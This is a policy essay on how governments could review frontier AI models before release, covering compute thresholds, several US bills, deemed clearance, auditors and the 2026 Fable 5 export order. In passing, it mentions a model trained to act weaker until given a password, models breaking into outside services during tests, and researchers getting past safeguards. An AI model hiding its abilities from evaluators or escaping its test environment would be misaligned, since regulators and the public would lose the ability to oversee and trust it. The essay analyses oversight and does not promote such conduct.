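| 10²⁶ operations (California, New York, Illinois) | No |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
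| FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers | No |
| Anthropic's framework | No, because the company is too small |
| Result in the hospital trial | Yes, if somebody runs the trial |
| Designation | Only if the agency learns of the model |

Even the EU might exempt this model, because a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and this one is a year behind. An exemption would be reasonable if defenders had used that year to fix the flaws that last year's model could exploit, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that many haven't.

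A better rule would use computation only to decide who has to run a short test, and the test result to decide who needs a full review. *Beyond Training* also treats computation thresholds as a useful pre-screen. With a threshold of 10²⁵, the small company would have to do a few days of automated testing for the regulator, which would probably reveal the problem. Designation could then cover models below that threshold, and company size could determine the fee.

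### When a changed model needs a new review

If five to ten American developers each released a model every ten weeks, as Anthropic did in 2026, a regulator that reviewed every version would have to do 26 to 52 reviews a year. Excluding minor updates would greatly reduce that number.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the federal voluntary scheme should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not new version numbers, according to Federal News Network. He is right that version numbers are a poor measure of danger, but small improvements add up. Suppose a 25% higher score triggers a review, and each version scores 10% higher than the one before. A regulator that compares each version with its predecessor would never review any of them, even though scores more than double after eight updates. Comparing each version with the last one reviewed would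 instead trigger a review of every third version.

A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. The FRONTIER Act's test is therefore whether the developer has made a *substantial modification*, meaning a significant change in how it deploys the model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature. This definition is nearly circular, and the bill gives the regulator 180 days to write proper criteria. Anthropic would require a new public report when a generally available model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards. A general release of Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, would therefore need a new report.

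The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a bad measure of how much it changes a model. Under the EU's guidelines, an outside company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't estimate that original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, as Freshfields explains. Later training by the original developer never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The one-third threshold exempts thousands of harmless adaptations, but it also exempts retraining that removes a model's refusals, which takes far less than a third of the original computation.

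New tools matter because internet access and a command line might let a model break into a hospital's computer systems, which it couldn't do if it could only answer questions. More computation at run time can also let a model solve harder problems without any change to its weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the EU's code lists both as possible reasons for an updated report but lets the developer judge whether the change is material. A regulator could instead approve a model for use with specific tools and a set limit on run-time computation. A developer that wanted to go beyond either would repeat the relevant tests, which would take much less time than a full review.

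### Internal use

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Meta disclosed a similar case on August 6. In Meta's case, a misconfigured test by Irregular, the contractor involved in Anthropic's incidents, let a model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

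Internal use can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper describe staff working with model versions that comply with any request, and models that can change company code or start new training runs. The models also change continuously, so there may be no obvious moment for a review.

California and New York require large developers to assess the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and to send the state confidential summaries every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", and the summaries don't have to include test data. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but only if they know the model exists. The bill's ban would apply only once the model leaves the company. The EU counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use in processes essential to a service for others. That might include a model that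 writes the code for a commercial chatbot, though the EU's research exemption makes this less clear.

The gap matters more as companies hold back their best models. Anthropic said in August that it used Model 2 heavily for coding and producing data but had no plans to release it. Axios reported on November 24, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers had not found reliable ways to control these models in internal tests.

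Those accounts come from unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check how capable or hard to control the models are. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A strict check at release would make it more attractive for companies to keep their best models unreleased. A company could use its best model internally to write software and to train a smaller model for sale, and the regulator would examine only the smaller one. The sales lost by not releasing the best model discourage this, but less so if that model speeds up the company's research.

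Starting the duties with internal use would remove much of the incentive to avoid them by keeping models internal. Whether the duties apply could depend on what a model has access to, since one agent with unsupervised internet access may be more dangerous than a model that answers questions from a thousand employees. Requiring full approval of every internal version would be impractical. Anthropic, for example, says it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. It would be much easier to require companies to notify the regulator before they give a model such access, and to place inspectors inside the company.

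### Open-weight models

The review should be stricter for a model whose weights a company wants to publish than for one that stays on the company's own servers. Wrongly refusing publication causes a delay, but the regulator can correct that later, while it can't undo a wrong approval. Determined people will also have years to retrain a published model and give it better tools, so the regulator should probably refuse publication if the model only just passes today.

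The FRONTIER Act sensibly treats publishing a model's weights as a possible substantial modification, even if the model is already on sale. A regulator could go further and require several months of hosted access before the weights are published. Some problems that testers missed would then come to light while the developer could still withdraw the model.

Revenue thresholds work especially badly for open-weight models, because free downloads earn nothing directly and a start-up's weights can spread as widely as a large company's. The EU avoids part of this problem by not applying its exemptions for open-source developers to models with systemic risk. If only models that had failed a screening test needed the extra reviews, there would be few of them, and developers of harmless open-weight models could carry on as before.

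### Foreign models

A national regulator has some power over a foreign company that wants customers in its country. The EU's duties apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Commission can restrict access to that market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a foreign developer explicitly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product there can become responsible for the model, under the guidelines that PPC Land summarises.

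These rules work on businesses, which have offices and bank accounts, but do little to stop a criminal who downloads the weights from a foreign website. If a foreign company publishes an equally dangerous model six months after a domestic one fails its review, refusing the domestic model has only allowed six months for repairs. The regulator should therefore plan for the foreign model's release.

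Chips offer a way to influence foreign developers earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. This could restrain the largest training runs, but it would hardly affect a company that needs only a modest number of older chips.

An international agreement could cover more models, though proposals differ on which ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set computation thresholds. The lowest threshold would regulate training from 10²² operations, while the most permissive bans start at 10²⁷. Two of the four would ban the small company's model, and the other two would require licensing or monitoring.

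## How the release decision is made

Once a law covers a model, someone has to decide whether the developer may release it. Lawmakers have to choose what evidence the developer files, who runs the tests and which side has the burden of proof. They also have to decide how long the regulator has, what happens if it misses the deadline, what conditions it can attach to a release, who can stop a release and where a developer can appeal. Two American bills show how much these details matter. Both would make federal testing mandatory, but under one of them a developer could do badly on the tests and release the model anyway.

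### A full design, step by step

The most complete published design is still the one in *Certified Safe* (2024). It describes a hypothetical new agency, the Federal AI Administration. For each large project, the agency would appoint a board of its own officials and independent machine-learning experts. The developer would have to satisfy the board before starting training and again before release.

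The process begins when a developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Projects below 10²⁶ operations usually leave the process at this point, and the others apply for *training authorisation*. In the most unusual part of the application, the developer has to predict, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at each *checkpoint*, an intermediate version saved during training.

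Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve 15% to 25% of a set of hacking exercises a third of the way through training, and the model solves 45%. The developer would have to revise its later forecasts, and the board could demand tighter security or pause the training. If the forecast is too high instead, the developer has to pay for protection that the model turns out not to need. Both penalties encourage honest forecasts, although an honest forecast can still be wrong if the model suddenly gains a new skill.

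While the model trains, the agency and the developer write two documents. The *certification basis* lists every requirement the model must meet, and the *certification plan* describes an experiment to test each one. This approach comes from aviation, where the requirements are very specific. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Officials add special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380. A requirement for an AI model might be that no more than one novice in 20 can use it to shut down a replica hospital network within two days. Training takes months, so writing the documents then adds little delay.

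The developer then runs the experiments and sends in the results as they arrive, with an argument for why they satisfy each requirement. The agency gets full access to the finished model. It repeats a sample of the experiments without telling the developer in advance which ones, and it can add its own tests that no developer has seen.

If the model fails a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model, or ask for permission to release it in a more limited way. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests, so many developers would probably prefer a limited release. For example, a model that is dangerous only when it can use the internet could go on sale without internet access.

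A successful developer receives a *deployment card*, which lists the permitted ways of releasing the model and makes all others illegal. The card can also require monitoring, an emergency shutdown procedure or protection for the computers that hold the weights. A second document requires the developer to keep repeating the evaluations after release as people find new ways to get more out of a model, to report incidents and near misses, and to admit inspectors. The agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

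### Five unsolved problems

*Certified Safe* grades twelve possible difficulties with this plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning they need much more work before approval regulation can succeed.

A company could release a model without permission, either by secretly using an uncertified model internally or by getting approval for one model and serving customers another. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI developer could train a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. *Certified Safe* suggests building checks into the hardware and protecting whistleblowers better, and notes that a Volkswagen employee told regulators the truth against his supervisors' instructions.

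It is less definite about how serious a related problem would be: developers faking their results. Repeating a secret sample of experiments helps only if the sample is large. Suppose a developer runs 100 experiments and fakes five, and a repeat always exposes a fake. An agency that repeats ten experiments at random has about a 42% chance of catching at least one fake, rising to about 84% if it repeats 30. If the developer fakes only the most important result, repeating 30 experiments at random has a 30% chance of catching it, so the agency should always repeat the most important experiments and choose only the rest at random.

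The second problem is that nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a general-purpose model. Aviation regulators built their list from decades of crashes and investigations. An AI regulator has much less experience to draw on and may assume that future accidents will resemble past ones. Checking requirements one at a time would also miss serious failures that arise when several harmless-looking weaknesses combine.

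The third problem is that, even with a perfect list of requirements, someone has to devise experiments that show whether a model meets each one. Even a large and careful experiment may not settle the question, as the inconclusive biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows.

The fourth problem is the falling cost of training. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold cost more than $150 million in 2024 and that training one with the same abilities would cost $1 million by 2028. The agency would need a higher threshold to keep its workload manageable and a lower one to catch every dangerous model.

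Safety checks take time and money, which could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. *Certified Safe* proposes doing the paperwork during training to limit the delay, but it does not claim to have solved the problem.

The plan's assumption that the agency would have few applications at once is out of date. It expects a developer to release a new generation of models every one or two years, and it treats the number of firms as a minor problem. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, an agency could still give a new generation the full process, but it would need a much shorter one for the versions in between.

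### A model under the American AI Security Act

A House bill, the American AI Security Act, would replace this long process with a single review shortly before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. They would also provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

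The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so they would in effect be binding. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model under what is called deemed clearance.

The Commerce Department would first have to write the regulations, which could take years. Suppose they are ready by early 2028, and a company wants to release a model we'll call Heron.

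| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2028 | 0 | The company gives the NSA access to Heron and the required information |
| March 20 | 19 | NSA testers find that Heron helps novices shut down a replica hospital network |
| March 31 | 30 | The first period ends, and the NSA uses its only extension |
| April 18 | 48 | The NSA recommends a stronger classifier and identity checks for users who want help with hacking |
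| April 30 | 60 | The final deadline passes, but the NSA has finished, so its recommendations apply |
| May 7 | 67 | The company finishes both measures and releases Heron |

The company needs 19 days for its repairs, about as long as Anthropic took to build a new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026. Nobody in this timeline checks whether the classifier works. If the NSA spent two weeks retesting, Heron would come out on May 21, and the law would need a deadline for that test too.

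If the NSA is busy with other models and hasn't finished by April 30, the company can release Heron on May 1 without the classifier or the identity checks. The public would then get a more dangerous version of Heron six days sooner than if the NSA had done a thorough review.

Sixty days is enough for automated tests, several weeks of expert probing and a short trial with volunteers. A biology trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would take 56 days in the laboratory, leaving four days to recruit the volunteers and analyse the results. The NSA would have to use faster biology tests or rely on trials of earlier models.

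The NSA's workload depends on how many versions count as substantial modifications. If every new version counted, and other developers released versions as often as Anthropic, the NSA would receive 26 to 52 a year. On average, it would have two to four models under review at a time if each review took 30 days, and four to nine if each took 60. These are small numbers for an agency as large as the NSA, but few people understand both frontier models and weapons, as the work requires.

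### Should a late review count as a yes?

Without deemed clearance, a regulator could block a model by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to appeal and no reasons to dispute. Officials also have a motive to wait, because the public will blame them for a disaster caused by a model they approved but will hardly notice the benefits lost through a delay. An administration could also use delay to punish a company it disliked. American courts can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but a lawsuit might take longer than the model's commercial life.

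A firm deadline for the review also lets a developer tell customers when to expect a model and rent the computers to run it. If a court treats releasing a model as speech, a review with a strict time limit is much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one without.

The case against deemed clearance is that it makes the public bear the risk when the government is slow. A president or Congress that disliked the law could cut the testers' budget and let every model through without repealing anything. Developers could overload the testers by submitting several models together, or answer questions slowly until the deadline passed. Customers might also assume that a model on sale had passed its review.

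According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe medicine, and Congress extended this to 180 days after the thalidomide disaster. If an AI regulator also had 60 days, it would face a deadline that proved too short for medicines, and it would have a less mature science of testing to rely on.

Whether deemed clearance is tolerable depends mostly on the developer's ability to take the model back. If Heron stays on the company's servers, the NSA can finish its review in May and order changes. Some harm may happen in the meantime, but the mistake can be corrected. If the company publishes Heron's weights on May 1, the NSA's findings on May 10 are useful only as a warning. A sensible law would therefore apply deemed clearance to hosted models and require explicit approval for open-weight ones, with a quick route to a judge if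 the regulator is late.

Two further rules would make the deadline harder to exploit. The clock should stop while the regulator waits for the developer to answer a question. The regulator should also have to announce when it clears a model without finishing the review, so that a hospital can take this into account before buying access.

### The other bills in Congress

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would also send models to the NSA, but would give the agency less power over their release. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that he introduced it on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would offer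 security guidance, but developers could ignore it and would not need permission to release the model.

The penalty for withholding access would be at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. That is less than 4% of a $1 billion annual AI research budget, so a court would have to set the fine well above the minimum to deter a company that spends that much. The Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

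Warner's bill contains a good idea that would suit any of the others. It would let companies that run critical infrastructure, and the companies that make their software, test how a new model affects their systems before its public release. A hospital's software supplier, for example, could then find and fix some of the flaws the model would expose.

The bill that MIRI analysed, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would make testing mandatory and have the Energy Department run it. The bill forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system unless the developer's duties are met, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. But those duties are only to take part in the testing programme and provide information. A developer that did both could release a model even if its test results were terrible, so the government would learn the results but have little control over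 the release. A separate draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes an evaluation programme with the same name.

The FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the bill from a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which they published in June 2026. That draft would also have overridden state laws on AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI, as the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

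Anthropic has turned its June framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts describes the draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

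This is a demanding standard. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers caused harm on that scale. But the test concerns future risk, so the absence of past disasters wouldn't decide a case. It is harder to say how a judge would treat many small attacks. If a model helped criminals carry out 300 attacks on hospitals that cost $5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the limit. The final text should make clear whether such attacks count together.

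Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block certain models and let developers challenge those decisions in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would test the models.

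The Senate negotiators' plan and Anthropic's draft both give the courts a role. Under the Senate plan, the government would block the model and the developer would have to sue, so the model would normally stay off the market during the case. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to sue, and the model would stay available until a judge ruled. The Senate plan suits a model whose weights the developer is about to publish. Anthropic's draft protects better against a government that abuses its power, and would be less dangerous with a hosted model if the judge could issue a temporary order within days.

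The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced in July, deals with what happens after release. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model that the department considers too dangerous, and would require companies to build the technical means to obey, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would be a useful addition to a review before release, especially one with deemed clearance, but a shutdown order could not recall published weights.

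| Proposal | Developer's main duty | Who judges the model | How the government could stop it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Give access before release and carry out recommendations | NSA | Release depends on the recommendations, unless the review is late | Introduced November 10; in House committees |
| Warner's bill | Give access 21 days before release | NSA, which offers voluntary guidance | Fines if the developer withholds access | Introduced in the Senate on July 21 |
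| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in testing and provide information | Energy Department | Ban on release if the developer doesn't take part | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo audits and publish reports | Private auditors | Relies on audits and disclosure | Introduced in the House; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans and report incidents | Registered outside evaluators | Commerce Department asks a federal judge | Shared privately with members of Congress |
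| Senate draft with a duty of care | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Disputed among the negotiators | Government blocks the model; the developer can sue | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to shut down or slow models; report incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Emergency order | Introduced in the House in July |

### What the new majority can change

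None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

They will do so in a very different Congress. In November the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

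Democrats will now choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. The FRONTIER Act may change the most. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda, so the bill they were negotiating with Klobuchar could become stricter or be dropped.

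The majority is still too small to pass a strict law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so it would need at least four Republicans. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing, and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. A bill with support from both parties, such as the American AI Security Act, is therefore more likely to pass than one written by Democrats alone, and deemed clearance may help attract Republicans who worry about delays.

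Disagreements among Democrats could also slow things down. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

### Britain and Australia

Britain has a strong testing body, AISI, but no law to support it. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee pointed out that the government has no power to demand access to models, developers have no duty to provide evidence before release, and nobody has the power to block the release of a dangerous model. AISI's tests therefore depend on developers' cooperation, and a company that disliked AISI's findings could release the model anyway.

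Parliament could close these gaps one at a time. A right of access would be the easiest to use immediately, because AISI already has the staff and the tests. A power to stop a release would require more preparation, including a standard of danger, a deadline and a right of appeal. It would also change AISI's relationship with developers, because the scientists they now share information with would belong to a body that could ban their products. Parliament could avoid some of that change by giving the final decision to a separate regulator.

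A proposal in Australia would require someone independent of the developer to evaluate the model. But an evaluation protects the public only if a bad result has consequences. Australia would also have to decide who counts as independent, which American lawmakers have disagreed about.

### Government testers or private auditors

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but cannot replace a government review, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The clearance argument is strong for weapons, where good tests depend on secret information. But the government could clear selected private experts, as Warner's bill would do for the outside members of a new AI risk board.

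The argument about capacity applies at least as much to the government. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 study in which only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI worked in government. Private auditors can pay more and hire faster, and a legal requirement for audits would give them a reason to expand. They would also face less political pressure than an agency whose head the president can fire at will.

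The main weakness of private auditors is that they may depend financially on the developers they audit. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the contract to one who finds fewer. Aviation has a related problem, since Boeing's own employees do some of the safety checks on its aircraft on the government's behalf. Private auditors also make technical mistakes, and several companies can end up relying on the same auditor even when auditors compete, as Anthropic and Meta both did with Irregular.

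The Great American AI Act tried to address this by having the Commerce Department oversee the auditors, which the draft called independent verification organisations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists that term among those the law would define. Oversight would help, but a regulator can do more to protect the auditors' independence by collecting a fee from developers, assigning an auditor to each one, and changing the assignment every few years. It can also repeat some of an auditor's tests and withdraw accreditation from auditors that miss serious problems.

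The June draft called for audits twice a year. A company that releases a model every ten weeks would release two or three between audits, so the auditors would often examine a dangerous model only after the public had used it for months. Regular audits are better suited to checking things that change slowly, such as a company's security, its record-keeping and whether it follows its own safety plan.

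Using both kinds of tester would therefore work best if they did different jobs. Private auditors could inspect the company throughout the year and try to break its safeguards before each release, while government specialists concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks. In Heron's case, an auditor could have told the company about its weak classifier before March 1, and the NSA could have spent its 60 days on the questions only it could answer. A public official should still decide whether to allow a release, because the developer can appeal that decision in court and voters can hold the government responsible for it.

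## What the United States and China do now before release

Until Congress passes one of those bills, American developers largely decide whether a federal laboratory can test a model before release. Since 2023, China has required developers to complete a security assessment before opening a chatbot to the public. American testers focus on hacking and weapons, while Chinese officials focus on what a chatbot writes about politics and other sensitive subjects.

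### Federal testing by agreement

In 2023, the Biden White House persuaded leading developers to promise to test their systems before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and the UK's AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

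In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

The agreements don't let CAISI stop a release. If its testers find something alarming, they can only warn the company and other officials. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

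### Why 90 days became 30

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21, 2026 that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it more widely. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) wrote that David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. According to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14.

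Developers wanted a short window because they earn nothing from a model until they release it, and a competitor may release a better one in the meantime. They also feared that a voluntary review would later become mandatory. A longer window would give testers time for experiments that take longer and defenders time to fix more software.

By AISI's timings, 14 days allows time for little more than automated tests, 30 days adds some manual probing, and 90 days would allow time for an eight-week trial with volunteers. But a 90-day review of Mythos Preview starting on April 7, when its first partners got access, would have lasted until July 6, almost four weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. The order covers only hacking skills, and for those 30 days is a reasonable compromise.

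The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order doesn't set a minimum time between sharing the model with them and releasing it publicly, so defenders may get months to prepare or almost no time.

The order forbids using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, but the text in the Federal Register shows that this ban doesn't cover the rest of the order. Another section preserves any power that a department already has under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used such a power to demand a licence.

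### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government helped test Fable 5 before its release on June 9, 2026, and approved the release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials then learned that Amazon's researchers had got past the model's safeguards.

The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official complained that Anthropic didn't take the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. The company received a formal directive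 at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The directive was an *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this one unprecedented in breadth. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened criminal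 and civil penalties.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers he relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the export regulations let the department require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The letter didn't describe the technical problem.

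Anthropic later tested eight other models and reported that all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. If so, a Chinese intelligence agency could get the same result from a Chinese model, so blocking the technique kept nothing from it. Administration officials told Fox Business that testers at Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would be much more serious, but the government published no evidence for it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is easier to check because it named the models.

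Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not a phone call. He named CAISI as the body that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers praised even the original safeguards. Officials never explained what would have been strong enough.

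The legal basis was also doubtful. Customers mostly use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The letter also covered the whole world, although the rule on military intelligence lists particular countries.

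On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. Their letter, the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order.

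The department loosened the order in two stages while Anthropic's engineers met with officials. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Eighteen days after the order, on June 30, he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

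In return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could demand a licence again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

### Political punishment or a missing statute

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". It argues that officials who have no published standard can call a model dangerous whenever its developer displeases them. The officials don't have to give public reasons, and the company has no regular way to appeal, so it has to negotiate in private. Cato considers the risk of retaliation especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech.

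Anthropic had reason to worry about this. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026, the government declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence for those measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported in August that the judge found them "illegal and baseless".

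That ruling didn't concern the export order, and there are good reasons to doubt that the order was a punishment. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic had a fix. It also asked OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, to limit its June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

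The evidence therefore doesn't establish a political motive. But Cato's argument doesn't depend on one, because a future administration could use the same unpublished process to punish a company, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

Five senators worried more about uncertainty. In an August 3 letter, they argued that customers and allies who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable may choose a Chinese one (US Senate, 2026). They cited a Chinese developer whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension. One company's share price is weak evidence, but a hospital or bank would have good reason to hesitate before relying on a model that could suddenly become unavailable.

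The senators asked for a law with public criteria that separate an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked the administration what notice companies would get, how they could present technical evidence, how long decisions would take and where they could appeal. If a law had set those criteria and answered those questions by June, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and a judge could have compared Lutnick's reasons with the criteria.

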